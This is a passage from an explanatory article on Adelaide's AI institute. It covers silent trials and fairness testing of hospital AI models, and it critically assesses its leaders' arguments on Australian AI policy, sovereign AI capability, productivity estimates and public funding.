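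Melissa McCradden, AIML's deputy director, works on how hospitals can do that checking. She trained in neuroscience and bioethics and was the first postdoctoral fellow in AI ethics at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and the Vector Institute, according to Adelaide University's *APrf Melissa McCradden*. She is also AI director at Adelaide's Women's and Children's Health Network, so she deals with these questions in a hospital as well as in research.

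Much of McCradden's recent work is about silent trials, in which a hospital runs a model on its current patients but hides the predictions from the staff who treat them. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened, so they can identify a bad model before it has worsened any patient's care. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, McCradden says that many models fail in real-world settings and that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. Teney and colleagues found the same problem in Camelyon17. A silent trial tests for it directly because it supplies the local data that a developer usually lacks.

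Hospitals don't yet have an agreed way to run these trials. McCradden's Project CANAIRI is trying to work out which practices the trials should include and when, and to write practical guides for hospitals. Its steering group had 30 members in early 2025, according to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025). They include Carolyn Semmler, who had written about doctors following bad AI advice, and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a senior research fellow at AIML. The project has since contributed to a review of research on silent trials, published in the journal *Nature Health*. The final guidelines are expected in mid-2027, followed by testing, according to *Bridging Healthcare Gaps with AI*, a sponsored article in The Chronicle of Higher Education. McCradden plans to release drafts sooner, which seems wise because hospitals are already buying these tools.

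A silent trial can also compare a model's errors across groups of patients, which is how most people test for algorithmic fairness. Common tests check whether a model gives positive results, or makes mistakes, at the same rate in each group. But both tests depend on the hospital's records. At a 2024 conference in Adelaide, Alastair Denniston of the University of Birmingham warned of a "fairness gap" in the data behind health AI, as Cosmos' *How healthcare is tackling the problem of fairness in AI data* (2024) reported.

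*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes cases where poor data about a group makes a model look better for that group. This could happen if doctors often missed the milder cases in a minority group. The records would then contain mainly the obvious cases, which are easy to predict, so the model would score highly for that group even though it was failing those patients.

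Even with perfect records, a fair model doesn't guarantee fair care. Suppose a hospital treats 50 per cent of city patients with a dangerous infection in time, and 35 per cent of those from remote areas. It then installs a model that detects 80 per cent of infections in both groups, so the model passes the test of equal detection. But 90 per cent of the city patients it detects reach treatment in time, compared with 60 per cent of the remote ones, who live hours away. The share of infected patients treated in time rises to 72 per cent in the city and 48 per cent in remote areas, but the gap between the groups grows from 15 percentage points to 24.

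Now suppose the hospital chose a model that detects 70 per cent of infections in city patients and 90 per cent in remote ones. It fails the fairness test, but 63 per cent of city patients and 54 per cent of remote patients get treated in time, and the gap shrinks to 9 points. Fewer city patients get treated than under the first model, though, and the hospital couldn't decide whether that's acceptable just by checking that error rates are equal.

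Researchers elsewhere have also distinguished an algorithm's fairness from its effects on people. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* presents a framework for healthcare organisations that assesses the two separately, and allows that an unfair algorithm can promote health equity and a fair one can worsen it. Narayanan (2026) goes further in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That claim is a bit strong for medicine, where a model that misses most infections in one group will almost certainly harm that group. But he is right that someone has to study the organisation as well as the algorithm.

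A silent trial measures how well a model predicts, but because nobody acts on the predictions, it can't show whether doctors would trust them too much or whether patients would reach treatment in time. To find out, the hospital has to start using the model, ideally for some wards or patients chosen at random, and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. If the remote patients still arrive too late, they may need an ambulance or a local clinic rather than a better model.

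## What its leaders argue about Australian AI policy

Melissa McCradden wants hospitals to check a model before anyone relies on it. AIML's most prominent commentators on national policy argue that Australia worries too much about AI and doesn't build enough of it.

The policy arguments in this section come mainly from Anton van den Hengel, Simon Lucey and the Kingston AI Group, which formed in September 2022 with 14 AI and robotics experts, including professors from eight universities. The group isn't part of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML), but the two are closely linked. AIML describes the group's campaigning in 2023 as "our important AI education and advocacy work", and van den Hengel chaired the group when he gave evidence to the Senate in 2024.

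### Does Australia worry too much?

Van den Hengel appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 16 July 2024. According to the University of Adelaide's *‘AI is the technology of our time’* (2024), his argument went roughly like this:

1. AI improves productivity "80% of the time" and makes new global business models possible.
2. Australia has focused on the risks of AI instead of the opportunity.
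3. This has made the country slow to adopt AI, and so slow to benefit from it.

The university's account gives no source for the 80 per cent, and it isn't clear whether he was counting firms, tasks or published studies. The figure also doesn't measure the size of the gains and losses. A tool that saves a clerk five minutes on each of four jobs and wastes an hour on the fifth improves productivity 80 per cent of the time, but the clerk ends up 40 minutes behind.

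Van den Hengel argued that Australia was slow, citing the billions that Canada and South Korea had spent on AI and Australia's rank of 93rd out of 133 countries for economic complexity, just below Uganda. The ranking measures how varied and sophisticated a country's exports are. Australia ranks low mainly because it exports so much iron ore, coal and gas, which has little to do with fear of AI.

Low public spending doesn't show that worry was the cause either. The 2024–25 federal budget set out A$39.9 million for AI, according to Science & Technology Australia's *Select Senate Committee Inquiry into Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024). About half went to the National AI Centre, and the rest covered industry capability, coordination and national security risks. With a total that small, the government can't have been spending much on AI's risks. Australia also had no dedicated AI law in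 July 2024, and even the voluntary guardrails were two months away, so any caution slowing businesses down was mostly their own.

In a 2023 discussion paper, which the committee cited, the federal government gave another explanation for slow adoption, blaming it partly on low public trust. Ed Husic, then industry minister, said in *Labor Considers an Artificial Intelligence Act to Impose 'Mandatory Guardrails'* that more people needed to use AI and that this required building trust. Robodebt, an automated government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, had recently given Australians a reason for distrust. Unlike optimism about AI, a right to challenge the decision might reassure someone who received one of those demands.

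The committee sided with Husic. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report*, published in November 2024, recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The law would define high risk by general principles and a list of specific cases, including general-purpose systems such as large language models. Two Coalition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented. According to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright pirates*, they wanted such a law only if it was "absolutely necessary", because it could hold businesses back when productivity was barely growing.

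Later adoption figures complicate both sides' arguments. The Australian Government (2026) reported in April 2026 that 40 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI and that Australian consumers ranked highly in using it, even though Australia had no AI Act and people were still worried about the technology. The 40 per cent may include businesses where staff only use a chatbot occasionally, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear or the lack of a law was keeping most people from using AI.

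Van den Hengel went further in September 2024, just after the government published the voluntary guardrails and proposed mandatory ones. In InnovationAus' *Lack of investment has created an ‘AI cargo cult’ in Australia*, he called the guardrails "entirely irrelevant because AI is not developed here" and compared the country to people standing on a beach, hoping someone else's AI would turn up.

This is wrong about the guardrails, which apply to organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it. An Adelaide hospital that buys an American model still has to decide whether to test it, who can overrule it and what to tell patients. McCradden's work on silent trials is about those decisions. Van den Hengel's argument is stronger if he means that the Australian government can't do much about how an American company trains its models.

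### Squaring this with a responsible AI centre

AIML's chief scientist made these remarks months before the institute launched the RAIR Centre. The Kingston AI Group's submission to the same Senate inquiry gives the best idea of how the remarks and the centre fit together. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, the group saw responsible AI as a way to strengthen Australia's reputation for premium, safe products. It wanted the government to define responsible AI so that companies could build it, to fund its development, and to be an early customer.

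On this view, Australia can sell safety research. Lucey made a similar connection in the institute's 2023–2025 report, writing that making AI safer requires strategic investment in universities and smaller businesses.

But the submission also called for support for whistleblowers and penalties for irresponsible AI. Penalties require rules, so the group that van den Hengel chaired was asking for part of what he dismissed two months after his Senate appearance.

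His argument is compatible with the RAIR Centre's work if he objects only to vague alarm and to rules that foreign developers can ignore, but not if "focus on risk" includes finding out where a model fails. Hospitals may need that work before they can adopt a model.

### What "sovereign AI" means

The second argument, which predates the Senate inquiry, is that Australia should have its own AI capability. In 2022 AIML and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, published a guide to AI. The University of Adelaide's *Tech and defence experts call to build 'AI Australia'* (2022) reported that the guide called for a commitment to sovereign research and innovation. Lucey's case at the time was largely about security. He said that defence, cybersecurity and the protection of elections increasingly depended on AI, and that there was "a global arms race" in all of them.

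People use "sovereign capability" to mean very different things. CSIRO told the Senate that it means being able to use a technology productively without any inputs from other countries. Even the United States fails this test if it is taken literally, because American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan. CSIRO took a more practical view in a 2024 report, saying that Australia needn't build a whole model provided it can manage how people use one and keep going if a foreign supplier raises the price or cuts off access.

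Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney distinguished three meanings that can apply to a particular model: the government controls it for its own secure use, developers trained it on national data for national purposes, or the country built it from scratch. Van den Hengel asked the Senate for a large language model developed in Australia and trained on Australian data, which is close to the most expensive of the three. The Kingston AI Group's 2023 spending proposal didn't include one.

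The case for spending public money on AI depends on three premises: AI makes a country more productive, a country that only buys AI has little say over it, and Australia can build something useful with public money.

### The A$200 billion estimate

The Kingston AI Group's main evidence on productivity is *Australia's AI Imperative*, an April 2024 report by the economist John Mangan. It estimates that AI would add more than A$200 billion a year to the economy until the end of the decade, and create 150,000 jobs (Davidson, *AI to create 150,000 jobs, claim the academics who study it*, 2024). The estimate applies only if key industries fully adopt AI at the core of their businesses. The University of Adelaide's *Greater AI utilisation could add $200 billion a year* (2024) describes the condition as introducing AI systems "to world standards".

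A$200 billion is about 7 per cent of an economy of roughly A$2.7 trillion. Other estimates vary widely. OpenAI put the gain at A$115 billion a year by 2030, but the University of Sydney (2025) called the evidence for that thin and noted that OpenAI had a commercial interest in Australian regulation. A model of generative AI by Lennox and Dixon (2026) at Victoria University projects a long-run rise in real GDP of 29.8 per cent.

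So the size of Mangan's figure isn't absurd. The timing is harder to believe, since few industries reorganise around a new technology in six years. Andrew Charlton, a federal minister responsible for the digital economy, has pointed out that general-purpose technologies have historically taken decades to produce measurable growth. EY (2026) modelled labour productivity by occupation and expects demand for workers to shift towards sectors that gain from stronger investment and household spending, while capital-intensive industries need fewer people.

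A bigger problem is that the estimate covers the use of AI, wherever it is made. A mine that runs entirely on American software would count towards the A$200 billion. Science & Technology Australia quoted the figure in its submission and then wrote that "such development of sovereign AI tech" would boost the economy, although the only condition it had just given was that industries make AI part of their core business. The estimate is a reason to help companies adopt AI, but it gives no separate reason to build models in Australia.

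Lucey and van den Hengel answer that the profits would go overseas. In Drastic News' *Australia Can Be A World Leader in AI by 2030*, which carried the Kingston AI Group's 2023 statement, Lucey compared the danger to what Uber did to taxis, where Australians would still do the work for Australian customers but a foreign company would take the profit. Van den Hengel told the Senate that mining and farming were at least as exposed as taxis.

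The comparison only partly fits. Uber can take a share of each fare because it controls the connection between drivers and passengers, but a company that supplies software to an iron ore mine doesn't own the ore or control who buys it. The mine could still end up paying a lot for software it can't do without, especially if there is only one good supplier. Competition between suppliers would help keep the price down, even if none of them were Australian.

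### Buying AI and having a say over it

Van den Hengel told the senators that Australia's position on AI was "largely irrelevant" because the technology comes from overseas. He argued that the only way to have a say was to help develop it. Capital Brief's *AI is changing the global economy. The role for Canberra is murky* dates the "largely irrelevant" remark to a Thursday, but the parliamentary record and the university both date his evidence to Tuesday 16 July.

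The United States gave him a good example in June 2026, when it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over concerns that users could get around their safeguards. It lifted the ban around the end of the month. Shen (2026) adds in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI* that Australia had already waited two months for an earlier, restricted version of Mythos. These models are especially good at finding software vulnerabilities, so the delays mattered for security as well as convenience.

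Olivia Shen accepts that dependence is a problem but thinks building a rival model is the wrong response. She argues that a country needs the best models with the least delay for finding malware or supporting troops, and that an inferior local model wouldn't replace them. She would put the effort into influencing how the United States shares its models with allies.

It's also unclear how much control a local system would give Australia. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* (September 2026) gives the example of a defence application that combines an American model with classified Australian data on Australian servers. The data may be under Australian control, but the updates come from Anthropic, and the next version of the model is mainly subject to American law. Australia could negotiate perfect access to one model, only for that model to be replaced within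 six months.

That objection is strongest against systems built on foreign models. If Australia trained its own model from scratch, no foreign company could withdraw it, but the model would still need imported chips and would fall behind without constant investment. A cheaper fallback would be to keep a good open model running on Australian servers, since anybody can download one. This would meet CSIRO's practical test of being able to carry on without a supplier, but it wouldn't give Australia the influence over the technology's development that van den Hengel wants.

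According to AcademicJobs' summary, a June 2026 report by the Tech Policy Design Institute uses "AI agency" instead of "sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to maintain access, control, choice and leverage. This term is more useful because a country can gain some of these without the others. Storing an open model, for instance, improves access and choice but adds little leverage over Washington.

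### What A$1 billion would buy

The Kingston AI Group set out its spending plan in *The $1 billion dollar question*, an essay in the 2023 collection on responsible AI. The main proposal was a network of research and innovation centres next to leading universities, with budgets guaranteed for at least five to ten years to attract talented people. The group also wanted shared datasets, computing for research, and AI education from primary school onwards. Van den Hengel later said roughly half the money would go to skills and half to innovation.

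The essay's economic case is fairly loose. It cites a forecast of A$315 billion for Australia by 2028, but that figure covers all digital technologies. It also says that each dollar of Australian Research Council funding returns A$3.30 to the economy. If that average held for a sudden extra A$1 billion in one field, the spending would be a good investment but would not transform the economy. It would return A$3.3 billion, less than 2 per cent of the gain that Mangan's report projects for a single year.

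The money wouldn't buy a frontier model, meaning one that matches the best in the world. CSIRO gave the Senate some illustrative costs:

| Approach | Nvidia servers | Cost of servers | With other costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a model on the scale of ChatGPT | 1,250 | A$563 million | Nearly A$1 billion |
| Adapt an existing model to Australian data | 50 | About A$23 million | About A$100 million |

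The server cost for the second approach uses CSIRO's price of A$450,000 per server. These figures are from 2024 and rely on an outside guess about OpenAI's equipment. Shen cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. She notes that France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have invested in domestic AI without producing a model that performs as well as the leading American or Chinese ones.

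Van den Hengel told the Senate that the model itself was only a "subsidiary benefit", because the people and infrastructure needed to build it would be the start of an industry. He also rejects the idea that Australia has to beat Microsoft. He said Australians installed electricity even though they couldn't outcompete America at it.

The first reply is better. Shen agrees that national AI skills are worth having, so the remaining disagreement is whether training a large model is a sensible way to get them. It might be, since some problems only appear at that scale, but nobody in this debate has shown that it would teach more than spending the same money on smaller projects. The electricity comparison supports the other side, because Australia built its power system with technology invented abroad, which is closer to running an imported model on local servers than to inventing a new one.

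The Senate committee similarly recommended more support for sovereign AI, concentrated on First Nations perspectives and areas where Australia already has an advantage, but not a government-backed general-purpose model. It agreed with the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that smaller specialised models and applications were a better use of resources. AIML's work with Cropify on grading lentils is a good example of this approach. Van den Hengel told the committee that the government should use public money to encourage private companies to build models rather than build them itself.

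AIML would benefit directly from the Kingston AI Group's plan. The essay proposes a centre at AIML and lists no other institution in South Australia, while its proposed centres in other states would each involve several universities. Lucey and van den Hengel are among the essay's 11 contributors, most of whom worked at universities that would also receive money. That is a reason to give more weight to the committee and the Productivity Commission, which don't stand to receive any of the billion. It doesn't make the plan wrong, though, and people who work in AI will know more about what the field needs.

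### Where policy stood in late 2026

The government didn't adopt the committee's AI Act. The Productivity Commission had urged it to pause the mandatory guardrails, and the commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort, because badly designed regulation could hold back adoption. This reasoning is a more careful version of van den Hengel's first argument. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, and the government's formal reply to the Senate in April 2026 both rely on existing law, including laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety.

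The main new body is the Australian AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.8 million over four years, not much more than the RAIR Centre's A$20 million. It will test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but it won't be a regulator. Its work covers much of what the RAIR Centre leaves out. Its work also depends on the idea that Australia can usefully examine AI developed in other countries, which van den Hengel disputes.

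The Kingston AI Group has got less funding than it asked for. The government lists A$362 million in research grants and A$1 billion for critical technologies through the National Reconstruction Fund, which invests in companies. Husic argued in 2024 that the A$1 billion was adequate. But that money covers other technologies as well as AI, unlike the A$1 billion the group wanted, and van den Hengel meant his proposed innovation money for riskier ideas from first-time founders. A new "AI Accelerator" will fund partnerships between businesses and researchers in 2026 and 2027. ATSE's *Unleashing growth* (2025) put Australia's investment in AI at just over A$300 million in five years and said that other governments had spent more than ten times as much.

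Politicians became keener on sovereign AI during 2026. Kim and Brown (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, described a speech by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as a turning point towards it. But about a month later, his deputy, Richard Marles, invited Anthropic in San Francisco to make Australia its "second home". An American company's data centres in Australia might help with access and jobs, but the company would still own the models.

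A separate Senate inquiry into AI and data centres was under way by September. ATSE's *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) asked for investment in models, datasets and infrastructure that Australians own and manage. In October, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reported that local technology companies and AI experts had told a Senate committee not to rely solely on American firms training their models in Australia. They wanted the government to buy from local companies, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Such a policy could create customers for Australian AI without a new research fund. The companies that might benefit now include van den Hengel's own, Metacognition.
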